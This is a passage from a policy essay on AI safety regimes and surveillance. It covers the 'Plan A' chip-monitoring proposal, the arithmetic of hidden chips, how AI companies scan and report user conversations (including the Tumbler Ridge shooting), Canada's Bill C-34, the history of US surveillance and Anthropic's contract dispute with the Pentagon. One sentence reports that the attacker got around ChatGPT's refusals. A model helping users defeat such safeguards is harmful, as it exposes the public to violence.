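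These limits also weaken one of Alexander's arguments. He points out that AI companies already monitor users, and says only Plan A would end this, because it calls for zero data retention in consumer AI. By the critic's figures, Plan A would end this monitoring only for weak models.

One of the scenario's authors conceded that the plan could work with a much larger private share, so the tiny allowance is a choice, not a technical necessity. The author's main defence was that the alternatives would be worse. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), summarises these as sabotaging China's projects, using up the American lead on safety work, racing to superintelligence, or shutting everything down. The scenario author thought that only a shutdown could plausibly carry less risk of surveillance.

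### Whether governments could already see everything

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that Plan A's verification system is designed to catch a country that breaks the deal, not to prevent officials from abusing it. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that the US government can already see what is happening in data centres if it wants to. The government can also take control of a company under the Defense Production Act, or block its models with export controls. The response argues that network taps would spread power, because the public and foreign governments could see what only the US government can see now.

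This answer works well for coercion, as the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests, but less well for users' conversations. A permanent tap could let officials get users' data without going through the companies, as they do now. Plan A would mainly publish information about how companies train models, and few people would want it to publish users' conversations too. Taps would therefore give governments a view of those conversations that nobody else had.

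Distrust between the two governments might protect users a little. If Chinese inspectors could read the traffic in American data centres, they could read trade secrets and officials' draft documents, so Washington would have a strong reason to insist on hashes. Beijing would have the same reason to keep American inspectors from reading Chinese traffic. But neither government would gain much by denying itself access to its own citizens' conversations.

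A commenter on the critique hoped that competition would protect them instead. If companies in several countries had similarly capable models, they might compete on privacy. European governments that relied on the same AI company might also audit one another to keep their state secrets safe. The critic doubted that foreign citizens could use a service built for governments. Another commenter, on the post announcing *AI 2040*, doubted that AI companies would stay privately owned, because a government that believed superintelligence was near would probably take them over. It would then own both the models and the means of monitoring their users.

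The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam made a broader constitutional objection, which Mowshowitz quotes. Naam accepts that Plan A was written by opponents of authoritarianism, but thinks its proposals are "profoundly authoritarian" and violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments. A supporter of the plan replied that AI would probably increase surveillance anyway, and that safeguards were likely to do more good than harm if someone also oversaw the people doing the monitoring. Mowshowitz complains that Naam compares Plan A with a world in which companies develop AI at full speed and nothing goes seriously wrong.

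Mowshowitz is right that the plan should be compared with a realistic alternative, but the danger of that alternative does not make every search in the plan reasonable. After *Chatrie*, an American court might well decide that copying readable conversations is a search. A register of data centre chips would be much easier to defend.

The power to switch chips off raises a separate problem, which is that officials could use it to punish critics. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, observed that some "pause buttons" concentrate power much more than others. A vindictive official would find a button that stops a single company's chips much more useful than one that stops everyone's AI, which would also hurt the government that pressed it. The software in Plan A could be either kind, depending on how precisely its operators could choose which chips to stop.

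Buterin also suggested agreeing in advance on the events that would make people more willing to accept a slowdown or pause, such as extreme pandemics or unemployment above 25%. People who expect AI to be harmless could then agree to strict controls, because they would not expect the controls to take effect. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the promise, since people have passed earlier warning signs with almost no hesitation. A government could also build the monitoring system in preparation and start using it before any of the events occurred.

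### When watching chips stops being enough

A chip register cannot recall a model that is already public. Plan A would leave existing open-weight models alone, and a good gaming computer can run the smaller ones. If one of those models could help someone make a biological weapon, the attacker could run it outside the monitored data centres. The plan would then have to rely on other defences, such as controls on DNA synthesis.

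Developers might also escape monitoring by training models on scattered hardware, but Alexander's figures suggest this is still difficult. The largest successful decentralised training run reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and it used specialised AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which is more than even the Chinese government could secretly recruit.

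The margin could shrink as people buy more devices. At current growth rates, production would double in the mid-2030s. If that seemed likely to happen, the authors would limit sales with tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so they couldn't train AI. Alexander stresses that nobody would need a licence for a laptop. But the state would decide what people's own computers could do, and it might want to find people who removed the restriction.

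Hidden chips are a more immediate problem. Suppose the world had 20 million H100-equivalents when the deal began, and the search missed 1.5% of them. Those 300,000 could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about ten days, enough to cross the threshold in the state laws. Plan A tolerates this because the monitored projects would have far more compute. It calculates that a hidden project would need over a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

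Smuggling would add to the hidden supply. Location checks can show that chips have disappeared, but the police would have to investigate dealers, shipping companies and large electricity users to recover them. This would mean watching people again, though investigators could start with evidence about particular missing chips instead of searching the whole population.

Better algorithms could weaken the system much more, because they let the same chips do more. If hidden chips make up a share s of the original stock, and algorithms become g times more efficient each year, the hidden chips can match what the whole stock could originally do after

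t = ln(1/s) ÷ ln(g) years

With 1.5% of the chips hidden, the results are:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for the hidden chips to catch up with the original total |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 10.4 years |
| 2-fold | 6.1 years |
| 3-fold | 3.8 years |
| 10-fold | 1.8 years |

This is much simpler than the authors' own model, and the monitored projects would improve in the meantime. But some dangers depend on what a model can do, not on whether it is the best. A larger monitored industry offers little protection against these dangers unless it produces better defences. Plan A therefore tries to slow the improvement of algorithms, so that most progress comes from chips that inspectors can count.

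How long limits on chips stay effective depends partly on how much AI progress comes from better algorithms. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes Krier, who cites Epoch AI for the view that better algorithms have mattered less, relative to compute, since compute growth sped up around 2018. If that trend reversed, chip limits would become less effective sooner.

Some participants in the debate think a sudden breakthrough on modest hardware is unlikely. One commenter on the scenario estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. Another, in the LessWrong discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, wrote that radical improvements that work with far less compute than the leading projects use seem rare. Even if they are right, a hidden project using unregistered chips would not have to discover anything itself. Plan A requires AI companies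 to publish their research, which lets citizens check the companies but would also let the project copy their methods.

Alexander accepts that watching chips will only work for a limited time. Once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, he writes in *Introducing Plan A*, neither country could be sure that the other wasn't hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Stopping technology from reaching that point might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general slowdown in economic progress, so he would prefer to achieve the deal's aims before then. Participants also discussed restricting the supply of chips much more heavily while letting research continue, which one of them thought could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. This would shift some of the burden from scientists to industry.

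### From machines to researchers

A government that cannot find every chip may try to control the ideas that make each chip more useful. A draft treaty published in November 2025 proposes controls on both chips and research. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and track chips to enforce the limit. It would also restrict dangerous AI research while preserving access to current AI applications that it considers safe.

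Inspectors can enforce the first limit largely by watching data centres. That would not be enough to enforce the restriction on research, because a scientist can work out a better training method on a whiteboard and test it on a few machines. To detect that, inspectors would have to find out what particular people were working on, by interviewing them, recruiting informants or reading their drafts and code. They might need to watch only thousands of people, but would choose them for their expertise, not on suspicion of a crime. This might lead students to avoid the subject altogether.

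A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A wanted even stricter rules. Only researchers with security clearance would learn about advanced methods, and telling anyone else would be a serious crime. Chinese officials would always be present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. The commenter pointed out that the United States has restricted the publication of military radar research since the Second World War, and that nuclear experts face tighter limits.

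One of the scenario's authors replied that such rules would have some benefits, but would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI, and that restricting speech is generally bad. The author was still open to the stricter version if it had enough political support and someone found a way to reduce the harm. Another commenter objected that if both governments knew about an extremely efficient algorithm and could run it on hidden machines, each could secretly break the deal. A secrecy law would keep the public from learning the algorithm but wouldn't stop the governments from using it.

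Plan A would also put researchers under observation, but it would require them to publish their work. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning after their release. Researchers around the world see the published results and debate the danger in public. The two countries' leaders then negotiate, and both countries ban the technique. Scientists could discuss the idea and criticise the ban, which a secrecy law might prevent, but regulators would still have to make sure that nobody was working on the technique in private.

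A ban on dangerous AI research would affect more people if the research needed less hardware. As long as it takes a huge data centre, inspectors can concentrate on a few companies and confirm much of what those companies tell them by checking the machines. If university hardware became sufficient, every machine-learning department could come under suspicion, and inspectors could no longer clear any of them by counting chips.

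## How AI companies monitor what users say

A company that runs an AI model may notice when someone asks the model for help with an attack, because every question passes through the company's computers. Controls on chips and research don't address such requests once the model is finished. Monitoring also affects more people, and more directly, than any other safeguard against dangerous AI. ChatGPT alone had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

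### From the classifier to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out the usual steps:

1. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. They include classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into categories such as "threat" and "harmless", and tools that compare uploaded files with known illegal ones.
2. Trained reviewers read a flagged conversation in context and look for patterns over time.
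3. If the user has broken the rules badly enough, OpenAI closes the account and tries to stop the person from opening another. The user can appeal.
4. Investigators look more closely at the few cases that suggest serious violence, with advice from mental health and behavioural experts on the difficult ones.
5. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible" risk to other people.

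Anthropic also runs classifiers on conversations with its Claude models and lets authorised staff read them to enforce its rules. Google has people review some conversations with its Gemini assistant, partly to improve the product, and has warned users not to type anything they would not want a reviewer to see. The three companies' consumer policies in late 2025 differed most in how long they kept data:

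| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | The same, but up to five years if the user allows training | 18 months by default; 72 hours if the user turns history off |
| Flagged or reviewed conversations | Longer if needed for security or legal reasons | Up to two years, and classifier scores up to seven | Reviewed copies up to three years, detached from the account |

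Anthropic has been less open than OpenAI about when it calls the police. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, described two conversations the company voluntarily reported within six weeks, and found no published threshold for either. One user had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. Police records revealed more cases, and the San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) counted at least nine reports that year about threats to the company's staff and offices. Five involved threats typed into Claude, and Anthropic gave the police information identifying the users even when its own security staff doubted the threats were credible.

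Any employer may reasonably report threats against its employees, but few can read the private conversations of the people they report. In these cases Anthropic monitored the conversations, judged the threats and was also the possible victim, which is a good reason for it to publish its criteria for reporting.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* that the victims were the attacker's mother and 11-year-old brother, five students and an educator.

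OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter from ChatGPT eight months before the attack. Ann O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers closed the account and considered referring it to the police, but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that a referral required. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* quotes reports that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, and that some saw signs of possible real violence. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them only after the shooting (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026).

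By then the attacker had used a second account, which OpenAI found after the attacker's name became public. Mark Follman, a journalist at Mother Jones, read large parts of both accounts. He told Vennavally-Rao that they contained long fantasies about mass killing and discussions of firearms and explosives. ChatGPT refused some requests, but the attacker got around the refusals. OpenAI has not told Follman whether its systems ever flagged the second account.

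Monitoring therefore failed in two ways. In June 2025 the software and the reviewers detected the danger, but OpenAI judged it too small to report. Later, OpenAI either missed the second account or did not act on it. Banning the first account may have made matters worse by letting the attacker know that someone had noticed, while the police remained unaware. Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the attack eight months later, since police would still have needed grounds to act.

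### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if it discovered the account today. The company no longer expects a user to reveal the target, method and timing of violence before treating it as imminent. It also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on its software's thresholds. O'Leary dated the work with outside experts on the referral criteria to "several months ago", so some of these changes were not a response to the attack. Solomon told The Logic that he still lacked detail about the proposals.

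OpenAI went further on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. It will also answer more cautiously if a user's recent conversations show warning signs. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly one for every 4.5 million weekly users. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for comparison. Outsiders cannot judge the new threshold without knowing how many referrals led to an arrest and how many frightened someone who had done nothing. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026).

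At least one referral appears to have been justified. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) describes a 25-year-old Florida man who told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which passed two months of his messages, without ChatGPT's replies, to the local sheriff. The woman, who had kept screenshots, told officers that he had been harassing her by phone and on social media. He pleaded guilty to three charges in August and received eight years' probation. The missing replies mattered little here because the woman had her own evidence, but in a weaker case a defendant might need them to show that he was writing fiction or had calmed down.

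### What Canada's bill would require

In June, the Government of Canada (2026) introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, saying that very little in existing law required online services to prevent harm. The bill was still in committee on 5 December, and MediaPolicy.ca expected members to consider amendments in the new year (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026).

The bill would not require companies to report users to the police. Geist (2026), in *Everything All At Once*, explains that companies would have to publish their criteria for reporting, "if any", and the number and circumstances of their reports. A review after five years would consider making reporting compulsory. If a user expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to stop the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service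 staffed by people. Penalties could reach 3% of a company's global revenue or C$10 million, whichever was greater.

Geist argued against compulsory reporting because it would weaken privacy and encourage companies to watch their users. Such reporting can reach a large scale. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material when they find it, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026, about 700 a day. Software can identify many illegal images by matching them to known copies, but it can't reliably tell from a sentence what the writer intends. If a company faced a fine for every threat it missed, it would have good reason to report doubtful ones.

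Even the milder bill could increase monitoring. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026) notes that the bill would not require companies to search for harmful content. But a chatbot cannot interrupt someone who expresses an intention to kill unless software checks for such statements. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion article in the Epoch Times, argues that unclear duties and large penalties would make companies overcautious. The bill could reduce that pressure by stating that companies may check messages as they arrive without storing them.

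### Why most alarms would be false

An example shows why companies are reluctant to report every user their software flags. Suppose a chatbot has one billion users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. The software detects 99% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 99 attackers and about a million innocent people, so only about one in 10,100 flagged users will be an attacker.

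Reviewers can improve these odds. Suppose that at each stage of review they keep 90% of the real attackers and clear 99% of the innocent. Alternatively, the company could raise the software's threshold so that it caught only 60% of attackers but wrongly flagged one innocent user in a million:

| Method | Attackers flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
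| Software alone | 99 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| Software and one review | 89 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Software and two reviews | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| Stricter software alone | 60 | 1,000 | 6% |

Two reviews make a police referral much easier to defend, but strangers will have read the conversations of a million innocent people. At ten minutes each, the first reviews would take about 167,000 hours. The calculation also assumes that the software and the two reviewers make independent mistakes, but a crime novelist's notes might fool all three.

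The stricter software spares 999,000 innocent people from review but misses 40 attackers. After Tumbler Ridge, politicians naturally focused on the missed attacker. If the company in this example dropped its second review and reported everyone who failed the first, it would report nine more attackers and 9,900 more innocent people, about 1,100 for each extra attacker. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the police do next. A phone call is a small burden, but an armed visit to someone in distress can be dangerous.

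### Chat records in court

The police can also ask for records themselves. Under its policy for governments, OpenAI (2026) requires a warrant or its equivalent before handing over the content of conversations, and at least a subpoena for other information about an account. It may make an exception in an emergency that threatens someone's life. Officials seeking a warrant can have OpenAI preserve an account's data for 90 days, and then for another 90. OpenAI tells users before disclosing their data unless the law forbids it or a warning would be dangerous.

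The requests OpenAI receives have increased quickly:

| Period | Requests for account information | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July to December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January to June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

Requests for content rose elevenfold in 18 months. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests but only one of the ten emergency requests, in which officials claimed that a life was at risk. In the same six months, Anthropic provided data in response to both of the content requests it received and seven of the 20 requests for other information.

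These totals are very small compared with the number of users. They also exclude cases that the company refers on its own initiative. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in one quarter of 2026, whereas governments asked it for content 146 times in the previous six months. For conversations about violence, the company's own threshold for making a referral may therefore matter more to users than the rules on warrants.

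Civil lawsuits can expose far more people. In May 2025 a US judge hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted until September and covered users who had no connection with the newspaper, but exempted business customers whose conversations OpenAI had agreed not to store. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper's side 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The research on unmasking pseudonymous accounts suggests that removing names may not hide the identities of people who have described their jobs, illnesses and families.

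OpenAI's promise to keep users' chats private can also protect the company itself. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, and the province's attorney general said the company had refused to share the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). In October, OpenAI challenged an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). OpenAI may have sound legal reasons to resist, but the records could also show whether it ignored later warnings. A court could examine them in private without weakening other users' privacy protections.

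### Identity and age checks

A conversation is easier to trace when the company knows the user's legal name. OpenAI asks some developers for government identification before they can use its most advanced models. It also estimates the age of ChatGPT users from how they use the service. Adults it mistakes for teenagers can correct the error with a selfie or an identity document. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI is working to apply stricter limits on risky information to anyone it predicts is under 18, even if their conversations show no violent intent.

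Bill C-34 would not set a minimum age for chatbots, but it would require those that may provide access to pornography to check or estimate users' ages. Geist notes that this could bring age checks to AI services. A service has to assess all its users to identify the children among them. For the bill's separate ban on social media accounts for under-16s, MediaPolicy.ca expects that platforms would approve most adults by examining their search and posting history, and would ask people who seemed close to 16 for photo identification or a face scan.

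Identity checks create new records that hackers can steal. In 2025 hackers obtained identity documents of about 70,000 users of the messaging service Discord, many of whom had submitted them to appeal a decision about their age. A company can reduce the danger by having an outside service confirm only that someone is over 18, and by deleting the document immediately. This protects young users but does little to identify a banned attacker who returns.

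### People with ordinary questions

Automated monitoring can seriously harm innocent users. In 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's infected groin for a doctor, at a nurse's request. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse. The company reported him and closed his account, and he lost his email, contacts and family photographs. The New York Times found that the police had investigated and cleared him, but Google still would not restore the account. The case did not involve a chatbot, but people now ask chatbots many of the same medical questions.

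In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled, in *United States v. Heppner*, that lawyer-client privilege did not protect a defendant's exchanges with Claude about his case. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose data to the authorities. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer and asks a chatbot to explain the charges may therefore create evidence for the prosecution.

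People may look suspicious simply for asking about politics. OpenAI's limits on details of past mass attacks apply to historians and journalists as well as would-be imitators. An immigrant who knows that officials have reviewed students' social media accounts may decide not to ask about a banned organisation. Such caution is plausible, since Penney found that Wikipedia readers avoided articles on terrorism after the Snowden revelations, but nobody appears to have measured it well for chatbots.

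Someone with violent or suicidal thoughts may talk to a chatbot because they are afraid to tell a person. If they expect the police to read the conversation, they may stay silent and lose that chance to get help, which can also be dangerous. In 2025 OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Separating self-harm from threats to others is sensible, but it is hard to do when someone threatens both themselves and others.

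### Designs that reveal less

Zero data retention protects users best among services that still run in a data centre. Software can check each message and block a dangerous answer before the company deletes both, so the company has little to give a court or lose to a hacker. But a reviewer has nothing to read, and the software cannot connect a user's questions from different months. OpenAI says some risks appear only as a pattern across a long conversation or several conversations. Under strict zero retention, staff could not have debated the Tumbler Ridge account, and the police would have had to look for the conversations on the attacker's devices.

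As a compromise, Anthropic's zero-retention agreements with businesses have let it keep the results of its safety classifiers, so it can notice that a customer triggers many alarms without keeping what the customer wrote. A company could also store only flagged conversations. In the example of a billion users, it would keep records on about a million people and delete the rest, but it would have no evidence from attackers whom the software missed.

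Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Clio, Anthropic's system for studying groups of similar conversations. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other private details, and software groups similar summaries. The model then labels each group. The system discards groups with too few users, then checks the remaining labels for private information. An analyst might see that many people want help with tax forms, without seeing any individual's tax details.

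Clio has found misuse that looked harmless in any single conversation, such as a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. It also revealed that Anthropic's classifiers had wrongly flagged people seeking advice on their CVs and players discussing combat in Dungeons & Dragons. But a lone attacker would probably go unnoticed in a larger group or fall below the minimum group size. Clio protects people mainly from curious staff, because software still reads the original conversations. Anthropic could evidently trace the spam network back to its members, since it closed their accounts.

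A model that runs on the user's own device can keep conversations from the company entirely. The police would need to search the device, for which US law generally requires a warrant. The user gets a weaker model, and the company gives up almost every means of detecting misuse:

| Design | Who can still read conversations | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | Software, briefly | Human review, patterns over time, evidence after an attack |
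| Storing only flagged conversations | Reviewers, and courts on request | Evidence about attackers whom the software missed |
| Grouped analysis alone | Software; staff see only summaries of groups | Most chances of finding a lone attacker |
| Model on the user's device | The user, and anyone who obtains the device | Detection, bans and referrals |

How much these losses matter depends on the threat. Someone trying to make a pathogen may need the model's expertise, so blocking the answer could prevent the harm even if the company doesn't store the question. But a patient attacker could split the request into innocent-looking parts, and the company would need some record of earlier requests to notice. Someone planning a shooting needs much less help, so refusing to answer may change nothing, and the main benefit of monitoring is the chance to warn the police. The case for keeping ordinary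 people's conversations therefore rests largely on crimes that people could commit without AI, rather than on the catastrophes that most AI safety laws are meant to prevent.

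## Whether security powers stay within their purpose

Records a company keeps to catch would-be killers could also help officials with tax, immigration or political cases. Legal powers can spread to new uses in the same way, and they often outlast the fear that produced them. The United States has a long record of this since September 2001. Two disputes over Anthropic's models in 2026 are more contested examples.

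### American surveillance after September 2001

Congress passed the Patriot Act less than seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. Only one senator voted against it. One clause let investigators search a home in secret and tell the owner afterwards. The Electronic Frontier Foundation counted 11,129 requests for such searches in 2013, of which 51 concerned terrorism and most concerned drugs. This was legal because the clause covered any federal crime, though the Act's supporters had talked mostly about terrorists.

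The government relied on a looser reading of the law to justify the mass collection of phone records. Schneier and Cohn (2026) recount in *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough* that the collection began soon after the September 11 attacks, based solely on a claim of presidential power. In 2006 the government secretly moved the programme to Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which had allowed only more targeted access to records. Section 215 covered things "relevant" to an investigation, and government lawyers argued that everybody's calls were relevant because a terrorist's calls might be among them. Phone companies then gave the National Security Agency (NSA) daily records of who had called whom, when and for how long.

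The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reviewed the programme in 2014, after Edward Snowden exposed it. An analyst who suspected a phone number could look up its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. The board calculated that if each number had 75 new contacts, a single search would reach about 420,000 numbers (75<sup>3</sup>). The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, the man who sent $8,500 to al-Shabab.

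In 2015 an appeals court ruled that Section 215 did not authorise the programme, and Congress passed the USA Freedom Act. The Act left the records with the phone companies and required the NSA to get a court's approval to ask about a particular number. Even this narrower system collected 434 million call records in 2018 while following 11 targets. The NSA stopped using it the next year. The oversight board later reported that the system had cost $100 million over four years and had only twice produced information the FBI did not already have. Section 215's expanded powers expired in March 2020, when Congress failed to renew them.

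Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has been more durable. Congress passed it in 2008, after the press revealed that President George W. Bush's administration was wiretapping without warrants. It lets agencies collect foreigners' messages from American phone and internet companies. A court approves the general rules once a year but not the individual targets, whose number rose from about 89,000 in 2013 to 292,000 in 2024. The database also includes messages that Americans send to targets, and the FBI can search it for those Americans by name.

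A court opinion released in 2023 revealed that FBI staff had searched the Section 702 database for 133 people arrested during the protests over George Floyd's murder, and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Those searches broke the FBI's rules. In 2024, Congress itself widened the permitted uses of Section 702, letting agencies gather intelligence on the international drug trade and vet foreigners who wanted to travel to the United States.

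The oversight board has judged Section 702 valuable, which it never said of the phone programme. That makes the power harder to give up and more tempting to use for something new. The law lapsed on 12 June 2026, but surveillance can continue under orders the court has already approved until they expire, usually after a year. A federal judge in New York held in a decision published in January 2025 that searching the database for an American generally requires a warrant, and anyone drafting a replacement law has to take that ruling into account.

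In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney compared 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency than without one. If the ordinary risk were 4% a year, the risk under an emergency would be 7%, so most democracies would still not erode. The comparison can't fully separate the effect of an emergency from the conditions that led to it, because governments declare emergencies when their countries are already in trouble, and a leader who plans to weaken democracy may declare one as a first step.

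Both sides of the argument about AI safeguards can use this history. The prevention argument assumes that a government would respond to a catastrophe with harsh powers and be slow to give them up. The American government did this after 2001, and its mass collection of phone records lasted 14 years. But a law against dangerous AI would also be a security power. Government lawyers stretched "relevant" to cover every phone call in the country, and they could interpret "autonomy risk" just as broadly. Expiry dates were among the few limits that worked. Congress had to vote repeatedly to keep Section 215 in force, and its opponents eventually defeated it through deadlock alone.

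### Bank reports and weapons inspections

Some safety regimes have expanded much further than others. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made American banks keep records and report large cash transactions, mainly to catch organised criminals and tax evaders. (The bank records in *Miller*, the case behind the third-party doctrine, existed partly because of this law.) Congress later extended the system to drug money and, in 2001, to terrorist finance. Since the 1990s banks have also had to report transactions that merely look suspicious.

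The reporting threshold for cash has been $10,000 since the early 1970s, when that sum bought about as much as $77,000 does today. Inflation has therefore brought many more ordinary customers into the system without a vote. In 2023 financial firms filed about 20.8 million reports of large cash transactions and 4.6 million of suspicious activity. In March 2025 the Treasury cut the threshold to $200 for money-transfer and cheque-cashing businesses in parts of California and Texas near the Mexican border, to catch drug cartels. It raised the threshold to $1,000 later that year.

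Nuclear inspections, by contrast, have expanded considerably but still concern buildings and materials, not the private lives of people who live near the sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that the nuclear material at civilian sites matches the operators' accounts. Its inspectors look for missing amounts large enough to make a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from them. Many governments then agreed to let the agency visit more places and test surfaces for traces of nuclear material.

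Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit plants that make or use listed chemicals. During some inspections, managers may cover sensitive equipment and log off computers that have nothing to do with the visit. Any member state can demand a surprise inspection of another, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

Governments can still use inspections to spy. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. That went beyond the purpose of the inspections, although the target was a government rather than private citizens.

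Much of the difference comes from what the two kinds of regime collect. Bank statements can help with almost any investigation, while a tax inspector has no use for a measurement of plutonium. New purposes for bank reports are also easy to add because the banks have already gathered the data.

Those under observation also had very different chances to resist. Governments and chemical companies had their own secrets to protect when they negotiated the inspection rules, and they can see an inspector arrive. Bank customers did not negotiate the reporting rules, and the law forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report. A bank can face a large fine for missing a criminal, but the law protects it from being sued for reporting someone innocent, so a cautious bank reports too much.

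Physical scarcity also helps keep security powers within their purpose. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints, because officials enforce them by tracking inventories and serial numbers. This supports Paul Christiano's advice to watch dangerous things instead of people.

A register of data-centre chips resembles nuclear inspections in most of these respects. A legal duty to report worrying conversations would be much more like bank reporting. The conversations would be useful for investigating every kind of crime, and users would seldom learn that they had been reported. Companies would be held responsible for threats they missed, while innocent people would suffer most of the harm from false alarms. Such a duty would probably spread beyond terrorism even if every official who proposed it meant to stop there.

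### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

Anthropic tried to limit a government's use of AI by contract. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI action plan, described how the terms arose on the podcast EconTalk (2026). In 2024 the Biden administration agreed not to use Anthropic's Claude models in classified work for domestic mass surveillance or for weapons that select and kill targets without human intervention. The Trump administration accepted the same two limits in 2025, when it expanded the contract to as much as $200 million. Then a new Pentagon official, Emil Michael, reviewed the contracts and decided the department could not accept the restrictions.

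Judge Rita Lin set out most of what followed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026):

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | The Pentagon asks Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic drops most of its restrictions but keeps the two. |
| 9 January 2026 | Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth orders officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. |
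| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to agree. He threatens to declare it a supply chain risk, or to compel it to provide Claude under the Defense Production Act. |
| 26 February | Dario Amodei publicly refuses. |
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announces the designation and forbids military contractors to do any business with the company. |
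| 4 March | Anthropic receives the formal designation. The same morning, Michael emails Amodei about a draft contract: "I think we are very close here." |

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

The two sides disagreed less than their public statements suggested. Anthropic already allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was practical. In his statement of 26 February, he said that they might prove critical to national defence but that current AI was too unreliable to control them, and he offered to help make it more reliable. On surveillance, he objected to what the law permits. He argued that agencies could buy Americans' personal records without a warrant only because the law had "not yet caught up" with AI.

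For that reason, a promise to obey the law did not satisfy him. Dean Ball pointed out that in many areas of national security law, analysing data bought on the open market does not count as surveillance. The Pentagon could therefore truthfully promise not to conduct illegal mass surveillance while using Claude to compile a file on anyone whose phone records were for sale.

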